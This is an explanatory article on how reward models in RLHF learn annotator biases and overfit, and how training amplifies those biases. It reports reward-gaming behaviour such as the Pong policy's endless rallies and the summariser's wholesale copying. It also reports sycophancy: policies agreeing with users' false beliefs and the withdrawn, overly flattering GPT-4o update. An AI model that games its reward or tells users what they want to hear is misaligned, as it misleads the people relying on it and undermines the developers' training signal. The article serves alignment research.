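# Annotator Bias and Overfitting in Reward Models

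## What is a reward model, and in what ways can it go wrong?

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to grade the output of other language models. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for better answers. Most reward models learn from preference labels, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt a human annotator chose. Developers then use the reward to train a chatbot or other model, called the policy, to give answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

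Training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are mistaken, so the reward model's errors matter. There are two main kinds. A reward model can learn the habits and errors of the people who labelled its data, and it can fit peculiarities of that data that don't hold elsewhere.

### Why developers train one at all

A language model's first round of training teaches it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text, which is a different skill from answering a question well. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch. For many tasks, nobody can write down what users want as a formula, so the mismatch can't be fixed by training the model on that directly. The paper gives the example of humour. People can tell a funny answer from a dull one, but no one has an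 objective test that does the same.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argued that having people grade everything during training would take too much human time, since reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience. They instead collected a modest number of human judgements, trained a model to predict them, and used that model in place of the human the rest of the time. They estimated that this cut the human interaction needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. Their tasks were Atari games and simulated robots, not text. Annotators watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better clip, because people were far more consistent at comparing clips than at scoring them individually. With 900 such choices, made in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

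Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model. About 5,000 human choices were enough to make it continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Training it to summarise articles took up to 60,000 choices.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the version that most people now have in mind. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers took the fine-tuned model, replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, and trained this reward model to predict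 the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce answers that the reward model would score highly. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### From choices to scores

Annotators supply choices, and the reward model has to supply scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of paired contests. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. Then

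P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, so a reward has meaning only relative to another reward. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

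Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become as likely as possible. For each label, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label moves the two scores. Its size equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 if the annotator chose A and 0.73 if the annotator chose B. Surprising labels therefore have the most effect, and a careless click on an easy pair is about as surprising as a label can be. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that one choice in ten was random, which stops the model from ever treating a human choice as certain.

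This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Here the outcome is "A won", and the features are the differences between A and B. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that if the score is a weighted sum, the problem is ordinary logistic regression on differences, and if a neural network computes the score, the model is still trained as a classifier with the usual loss. A reward model is therefore a classifier of pairs from which developers take a score, and it can have the same problems as other classifiers.

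Sun and colleagues also point out that reward models are trained on very few comparisons per answer. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of competing models, 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons each. In a reward model's training data, an answer is typically compared with one other answer, once. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the reward model has to rely on features that many answers share, such as length, vocabulary, tone or layout. This lets it score answers that no annotator has seen, but it also means that any feature that tends to go with winning raises an answer's score, whether or not it was the reason for the win. A feature that raises the score without being the reason is called a shortcut.

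### Putting the score to use

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. A developer draws n answers from the policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and it normally comes with a brake. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy on a modified reward,

R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

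where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and ρ the policy it started as. The second term lowers the reward of an answer that the new policy gives more often than the old one did. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model has had training.

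The best possible policy under this rule gives each answer with a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Take the two answers with scores 2 and 1, and a starting policy that gives them equally often. With β = 1, the trained policy would give A 73% of the time, the same share as the annotators who preferred it. With β = 0.1, it would give A more than 99.99% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 for their two summarising tasks. A fairly mild preference among annotators can therefore lead the policy to give the preferred answer almost every time, although real training runs do not reach this optimum. If training against a flawed reward goes on too long, true quality stops rising while the reward continues to climb, which is called over-optimisation.

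### Noise, and three errors that are not noise

Annotators often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those who produced none of it agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. The InstructGPT paper cites a similar figure, 73%, for researchers judging summaries in an earlier OpenAI project. Ziegler and colleagues had a harder task, choosing the best of four texts, and agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

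These rates limit how accurate a reward model can appear. If two annotators agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always chose the more popular answer would match a randomly picked annotator between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure is 73% if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which annotators are evenly split, and 84% if it is spread evenly over all pairs. The InstructGPT reward models' accuracy of 72.4% is therefore better than it sounds, because the limit was not much higher.

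People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%).

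Much of the disagreement between annotators is label noise, meaning errors that point in no consistent direction and average out over many labels. Noise slows learning but doesn't change which answer the model eventually learns is better. If one choice in ten is a coin toss, an answer that everyone would prefer still wins 95% of its comparisons. But not all disagreement is noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found diverging preferences in more than 30% of the examples. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt, where sensible people want different answers.

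**Annotator bias** is annotators' systematic tendency to favour something other than the quality their labels should record. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer, and annotators like length enough to add one point to its score. The longer answer will win 73% of the time. Collecting more labels of the same kind won't remove this bias. A hundred labels will measure the longer answer's share of wins to within about four percentage points, and ten thousand to within half a point, but the share will still be 73%, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will add a point for length.

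In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each annotator judges an answer by its true value plus a personal bias, and the Bradley-Terry formula follows if the differences between those biases scatter randomly around zero. A bias that annotators share does not scatter around zero, and nothing in the loss distinguishes it from quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that hiring more annotators does not solve the problem, because pooling their choices produces one score that depends on who was asked and how the choices were combined, rather than a neutral human preference.

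Ziegler and colleagues' summarising policy learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on the other. Annotators preferred these copies to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, but the researchers doubted that this explained such a strong preference. They suspected that some annotators checked mainly for copying because it was quick to do. If so, the labels partly reflected how easy a summary was to verify.

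A more familiar case is flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

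**Overfitting** means fitting details of the training sample that do not hold for new cases. It can happen even when the annotators are faultless. If ten pairs of answers have 10,000 irrelevant features, each appearing in just one answer of every pair, about ten of those features will by chance appear in the winning answer all ten times, and a flexible model can learn to reward any of them. With twenty pairs, the expected number falls to about 0.01. More data therefore reduces overfitting if the data are really new, though it does not reduce bias.

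A reward model can overfit when its training comparisons are not independent, as happened with InstructGPT. Ranking nine answers to one prompt yields 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them, so the pairs add many rows to the dataset but little new information. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step prevented this and made the model much more accurate on new comparisons.

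**A change of domain** is a difference in kind between the cases a reward model trained on and the cases it must score. Christiano and colleagues produced a clear example with Pong. In one test, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, when the policy was still playing badly. The resulting reward model captured only part of what makes for good play, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The labels came from the game's own score rather than from humans, so annotator bias cannot explain the failure. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover.

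For language models, the domain can change in subject, difficulty or format. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for reasoning tasks and concludes that many reward models, especially those that output only a score, still handle all three kinds of change poorly. As in Pong, training the policy also changes the domain by itself, because the policy's answers drift away from those that annotators compared.

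The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on labels held back from training. This check detects overfitting, but it detects a change of domain only if the held-back labels come from the new domain, and it cannot detect any bias that those labels share with the training labels. Ouyang and colleagues tried a stricter version in which they split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, which is good evidence that the reward models had not just memorised the quirks of particular people. It is little evidence about biases common to all five groups, because all the annotators had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

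### Two meanings of "fine-tuned classifier"

The term "fine-tuned classifier" refers to two kinds of model that are easy to confuse. For the first kind, a developer fine-tunes a language model on human labels, as in InstructGPT. For the second, a large model grades a set of answers, and a developer fine-tunes another, often smaller, model to reproduce the grades. A growing number of classifiers are of the second kind, usually because labels written by a model are cheap. When such a classifier's job is to grade answers, it is often called a fine-tuned judge.

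The three errors apply to both senses, but in the second the annotator is a machine, and its biases may differ from human ones. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data automatically, reports that in a check of 300 samples, people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, while different language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The higher agreement could mean that the models judge more reliably, but it could equally mean that they share the same biases, and we can't tell which from agreement rates alone.

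Labels from language models look less reliable when compared with human judgments. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) trains a scorer for grammar correction on preferences written by language models, keeping only the pairs on which three model judges were unanimous. Four people then checked 50 of the retained pairs. They reached a consensus on 62% of them, and the models' label matched that consensus 77% of the time. In text classification, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that 13 language models matched a human coder about 89% of the time on texts where two other coders agreed, and 66% of the time where those two disagreed. The lower figure probably reflects unclear texts more than bad models, but a classifier fine-tuned on such labels will still treat them all as equally certain.

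### Learned rewards in 2026

Human preferences were once the main source of reward for language models, but are now used alongside two others. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists these as automatic checks, which compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run a program, and rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model marks one by one. Automatic checks are hard to fool but only work for tasks with checkable answers. Preference reward models can score anything, but they are prone to all the errors above.

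Developers have accordingly split the work between automatic checks and reward models. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which documents an open model from NVIDIA, automatic checks drive the main stage of reinforcement learning, and a separate RLHF stage follows to improve the quality of interaction. Its successor, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), combines the two and sends each sample to a checker or a reward model depending on the task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the single-number reward model and, for tasks that are hard to check, uses a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement before giving a verdict and is guided by rubrics and a small set of human labels. The generative reward model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) still trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a loss much like the one given earlier.

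In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe training Amazon's Rufus-Air model in eight stages. They put the classic Bradley-Terry reward model in the last stage because they considered its reward the easiest to game and wanted to expose the policy to it for as short a time as possible. They describe Bradley-Terry scores as unbounded and noisy, and note that a higher score does not always mean a better answer. In failed trials with prompts from one varied dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. They also left out prompts with complicated constraints because the reward model could not score them reliably. The stage worked with a simpler set of prompts. With another language model as the judge, the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 39% to 53% on creative writing and from 83% to 89% on hard general prompts.

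## What do human preference labels record besides quality?

A preference label shows which answer won but not why. To infer the reasons, researchers usually list traits on which the two answers differ, such as length or tone, and estimate how much each trait changes the chance of winning when the others stay the same. This can separate the effect of length from that of formatting, but not the effect of either from that of quality unless somebody has also measured quality, and usually nobody has. A better method is to change one trait deliberately and compare the annotators' verdicts with those of people who examined the answers closely, but this is expensive and rare.

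Much of the evidence comes from four public datasets. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful of two answers. The second consists of votes from Chatbot Arena. For PRISM, about 1,400 people living in 35 countries scored answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers that one model had written to reflect diverse values.

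### Length and formatting

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the scores that each PRISM participant gave to different answers to the same prompt. They adjusted for the model that wrote each answer, the answer's position on the screen and eleven other traits. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, the largest effect of any trait. The figure was 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings, while refusal language lowered the score by 2.14 points. When both answers came from the same model, the effect of length fell to 1.84 points. The median answer was only 57 words long, so the result may not apply to answers of several pages.

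The longer answers may have been better, and Chen and colleagues did not check accuracy independently. Their participants thought longer answers were more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names, a crude measure of factual content, made almost no difference. People seem to have used length as a cue for substance. But a longer answer of the same density also contains more facts in total, so sensible judgement could produce the same result.

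A regression like this can only find traits that somebody thought to list. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found traits automatically. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They trained a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference with about four of 32 possible features, and used a language model to put the features into words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. Averaged over seven datasets, predictions from these few features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing.

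On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. Formatting therefore affects preferences separately from length, but again these results don't show that it does so separately from quality, since a list can be easier to use. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, where correctness might outweigh style.

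In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. The annotators were probably penalising irrelevance rather than showing indifference to the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could learn to penalise the topic, including in answers to people who ask about it.

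### Confident tone

The evidence on confidence is stronger because it comes from an experiment. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or with caution and uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, a second scored its overall quality and a third rated how assertive it sounded. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. They left refusals out of the comparison because the cautious instruction had made refusals far more common.

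Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, and by more when the answers were assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and asserted less. A real difference in accuracy therefore can't explain why crowdworkers distrusted the cautious answers. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks may not have been perfectly neutral.

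Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may come across as assertive. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers mixed in some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly called these irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factually accurate, despite instructions to judge the facts in absolute terms. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of accuracy, and a confident tone may well affect it too by creating a good impression. Factual errors also lowered overall scores much less than refusals did.

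Whether people prefer confident answers varies by dataset. Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF. In PRISM, whose researchers had encouraged people to raise contentious topics such as abortion and religion, giving definitive opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether human choices reward sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 traits, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. They then fitted

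P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φ is +1 if answer A has more of a trait, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each weight α measures how much annotators reward that trait, and the method kept weights near zero unless the data supported a larger value. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the difference in scores built from traits that people can read.

The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (roughly 72%). No single trait changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24, so even the largest effect is modest for any one pair. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors when the researchers varied the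 analysis, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chance of winning.

This analysis separates agreement from truthfulness only as well as GPT-4 could distinguish them. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they knew the right answer. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that endorsed it convincingly. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A vote for the endorsement is plainly an error here. But the crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's belief, so the test measures how well they could spot a persuasive falsehood and gives little evidence about whether people enjoy hearing that they are right.

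Agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour, and a measure that ignores this will exaggerate annotators' bias toward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The model matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. The table gives the share of pairs in which annotators chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

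| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, most of the advantage of agreeing with the user disappears when the user's moral claim is invalid, roughly as one would expect if annotators care whether the user is right. In Community Alignment, the advantage becomes slightly negative for invalid claims. Chatbot Arena's voters reward agreement most when the claim is invalid. These differences aren't adjusted for length or tone, so they don't isolate the effect of agreement, which Sharma and colleagues tried to do. They still count against the idea that annotators everywhere simply like flattery.

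*Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a similar pattern among arena voters. It compares datasets using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, which is positive if people tend to choose answers with a given trait. For the trait of agreeing with users even when they are factually wrong, kappa was +0.29 in arena data, −0.08 in PRISM and −0.36 in MultiPref, another preference dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such differences come from how each project collects its labels. Arena visitors may pick whichever answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may have been more conscious of questions of value.

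### Familiar wording, dialect and group identity

People tend to think better of text that is easy to read, whatever its content. Psychologists call this processing fluency, and Chen and colleagues mention it as one reason why concrete features of an answer might affect its rating. It suggests that annotators should favour familiar wording, but the studies of labels described above show little sign of this. When Hosking and colleagues had models use long words and technical terms, quality scores rose slightly, and rated complexity correlated with quality at 0.53. Some of the increase was deserved, since the researchers' own checks found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers. Movva and colleagues found that slang and informal language helped on Reddit, by 7 points, while an informal tone was what PRISM participants disliked most. None of these experiments varied familiarity alone,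 so the bias remains plausible but unproven.

Evidence about dialect comes mainly from reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents biases against African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in reward models with 2 to 20 billion parameters. It also traces the public preference datasets behind those models and uses a dialect classifier to estimate how much African American Language each model was trained on. This matters because annotators can express a preference only on traits that differ within a pair. If both answers are always in standard English, the labels record nothing about dialect, and a reward model may score the dialect lower because it was absent from the training answers, even if the annotators had no bias against it.

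Annotators' identities also affect their labels, at least on some topics. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that people's beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic, and that language datasets align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. But identity is a poor predictor of which answer an individual will prefer. When Chen and colleagues added annotators' demographic details and experience with language models to their predictions for PRISM, accuracy on new conversations fell by 0.55 percentage points.

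### Labels that may not record a preference

All these analyses assume that annotators had a preference, even if it was for the wrong thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this assumption is often false. They draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to describe three ways it can fail.

An annotator may label a response without having a view of its quality. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers close to random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator who has to score a routine greeting may give a score for the same reasons.

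The annotator may also build a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. People respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. They sometimes choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher score. Such a preference contains some information about what the person values, but it may change with the wording.

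Finally, annotators may interpret the same instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values, but it comes from unclear instructions. Asking the same annotator again won't reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

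Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the first two problems in PRISM by finding cases where a participant had scored near-identical material more than once. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%). In 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences built on the spot, four as failures to do the task properly and one as a real but unsettled view. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Because the 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, these proportions don't describe scores in general. The researchers called a case a non-attitude if its content gave no basis for a preference, so their finding that non-attitudes cluster on generic content is close to true by definition.

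Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for much the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the time the same person's ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the other prompt in the pair, which asked how to raise a reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

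Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, whereas the two groups should have roughly the same average if inconsistency were random noise around a common average. The paper's abstract gives 13.2 points as the shift in mean ratings from filtering, but the results section gives it as the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If it is the gap, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

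It is also unclear which half was right. Someone who rates nearly every prompt at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings might produce consistency rather than result from it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent annotators beforehand. They reject carelessness as a full explanation because the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

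They acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question, and that people probably judge consistently when one answer is clearly better. They expect the problem mainly with value-laden or ambiguous material, and accept that nobody knows how common it is in companies' datasets. Their results also call for caution because both tests used scores, while most reward models learn from choices. A participant who scores the same greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to the same alternative on both days.

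### The annotator's passing state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that an annotator's condition while working is another source of error. This includes attention, so fatigue would count, but their main concern is distress. Much annotation work involves long hours, low pay and disturbing material. They suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer answers offering immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

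In their simple model, a fraction f of the labels comes from people in an altered state that raises the chance of choosing a validating answer by δ, so the overall chance rises by f × δ. If 20% of labels are affected and the shift is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the validating answer, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.12. This bias, like any shared bias, does not average out. Shared conditions also make the labels less informative. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data are worth about as much as labels from 48 independent annotators.

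These figures are illustrations, and the hypothesis is untested. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim direct evidence that such strain has altered preference labels. Their most direct prediction is that an annotator's preference for validating answers grows as they see more distressing material. Testing this would require records of individual annotators that only the companies hold. Stable preferences through long sessions, after allowing for changes in the prompts, models and instructions, would be evidence against the hypothesis.

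### Bias or legitimate taste?

Some of these annotator preferences may be reasonable. A longer answer may be more complete, a list may be easier to follow, and a user with a sound argument deserves agreement.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) formally defines a trait as spurious if it gives no further information about an answer's true reward once you know the prompt and the answer's other traits. Whether a trait is spurious therefore depends on which other traits researchers measure. Suppose the true reward depends only on completeness, and longer answers are usually more complete. Length is then spurious if completeness is measured, but relevant if it isn't, because length carries information about completeness. Applying the definition also requires knowing the true reward, which preference labels cannot supply, because many different reward functions fit the same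 comparisons, however many comparisons are collected.

Telling bias from preference takes evidence from outside the labels. We can reasonably call a trait's influence a bias if it leads annotators away from what the instructions asked them to judge, or if they would change their choice after checking the facts. It is a preference if they would stand by the choice. We can test this by checking whether they repeat the choice on another day, keep it when the wording changes, and ask for the same trait in their own words.

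The extra trust in assertive answers is a bias by this definition, because Hosking and colleagues asked people to find factual errors, and a confident tone made them worse at it. The effect of length partly reflects bias and partly reflects what people want. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But a one-standard-deviation difference in such requests changed the effect of length by only 0.78 points, compared with an average effect of 5.56. Their method also missed most such requests, so the size of the legitimate part is uncertain.

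Formatting seems more like a matter of taste. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. A reward model that gives a response the same score for every user will go against these annotators' preference, even though no one mislabelled anything.

Some preferences are sincere but still unsuitable for training. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and Movva and colleagues found that the voters were often choosing unsafe answers over proper refusals. These voters may have sincerely preferred the unsafe answers. The chatbot's developer has to decide whether to provide such answers, because measuring preferences more accurately won't settle that question.

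Agreement with the user can reflect quality or bias, depending on whether the user is right, and a preference label doesn't record whether they were. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels may correctly favor agreement and still train a model to favor agreement in general.

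## How does a bias in the labels reach the policy?

The effects that Sharma and colleagues measured in preference labels were all modest, but training can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong tendency in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show this mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. They then trace a preference for agreement from the labels to the reward to the policy.

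### From the labels to the reward

For a prompt x with an agreeing answer y₁ and a correcting answer y₀, let P be the probability that an annotator chooses y₁. The log-odds are ln(P / (1 − P)), which is zero if annotators are evenly split and positive if most choose the agreeing answer. Let B be the average log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Let the reward gap Δ be the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. These averages weight each answer by how often the starting policy gives it.

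Shapira and colleagues prove that Δ is positive exactly when B is positive. They assume unlimited labels, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and annotators whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is then lowest when the predicted probability of every choice equals the real one, so

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)) = P, and therefore r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Averaging over all the mixed pairs gives Δ = B. If annotators pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, the reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405.

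Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and a bad enough fit can break the result. In one of the paper's examples, annotators usually prefer a correcting answer c to an agreeing answer b, b to another correcting answer d, and d to c. No set of scores can reproduce a circle like that. B is +0.32 in this example, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. Shapira and colleagues therefore also prove a version that allows for error. If the true and predicted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by ε on average, then

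Δ ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points, a 60–40 preference for agreement guarantees a positive gap.

### From the reward to the policy

In Ziegler and colleagues' formula, β was the price of moving away from the starting policy, which is still its common meaning. Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of optimisation, which is one divided by that price, so a larger β now means a stronger push towards high rewards. The formula for the best possible policy then becomes

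π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(βr(x,y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the answers of the starting policy ρ, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales.

Now let g(x, y) measure any trait of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g changes by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance over the starting policy's answers, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when answers that have it tend to carry a larger weight e^(βr). It makes no difference whether the trait is the reason for the high reward. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change is

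p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the share of the starting policy's answers that have the trait, m₁ is their average weight and m₀ is the average weight of the others. When β is small, the weight is roughly 1 + βr, and the sign of the change depends only on the reward gap Δ. This completes the chain, since Δ has the same sign as the annotators' average log-odds.

In the earlier example, annotators pick agreement 60% of the time. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers have another, an agreeing answer gets 1.5^β times the weight of a correcting one.

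| β | Relative weight of an agreeing answer | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% | 37% |

At β = 10 (a penalty of 0.1 in the older notation), a policy that initially agreed in 30% of its answers comes to agree in nearly all of them, although the annotators chose the agreeing answer only 60% of the time.

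Best-of-n sampling has a similar rule. Let U(y) be the share of the starting policy's answers whose reward is no higher than that of y. The average of g then changes by

n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

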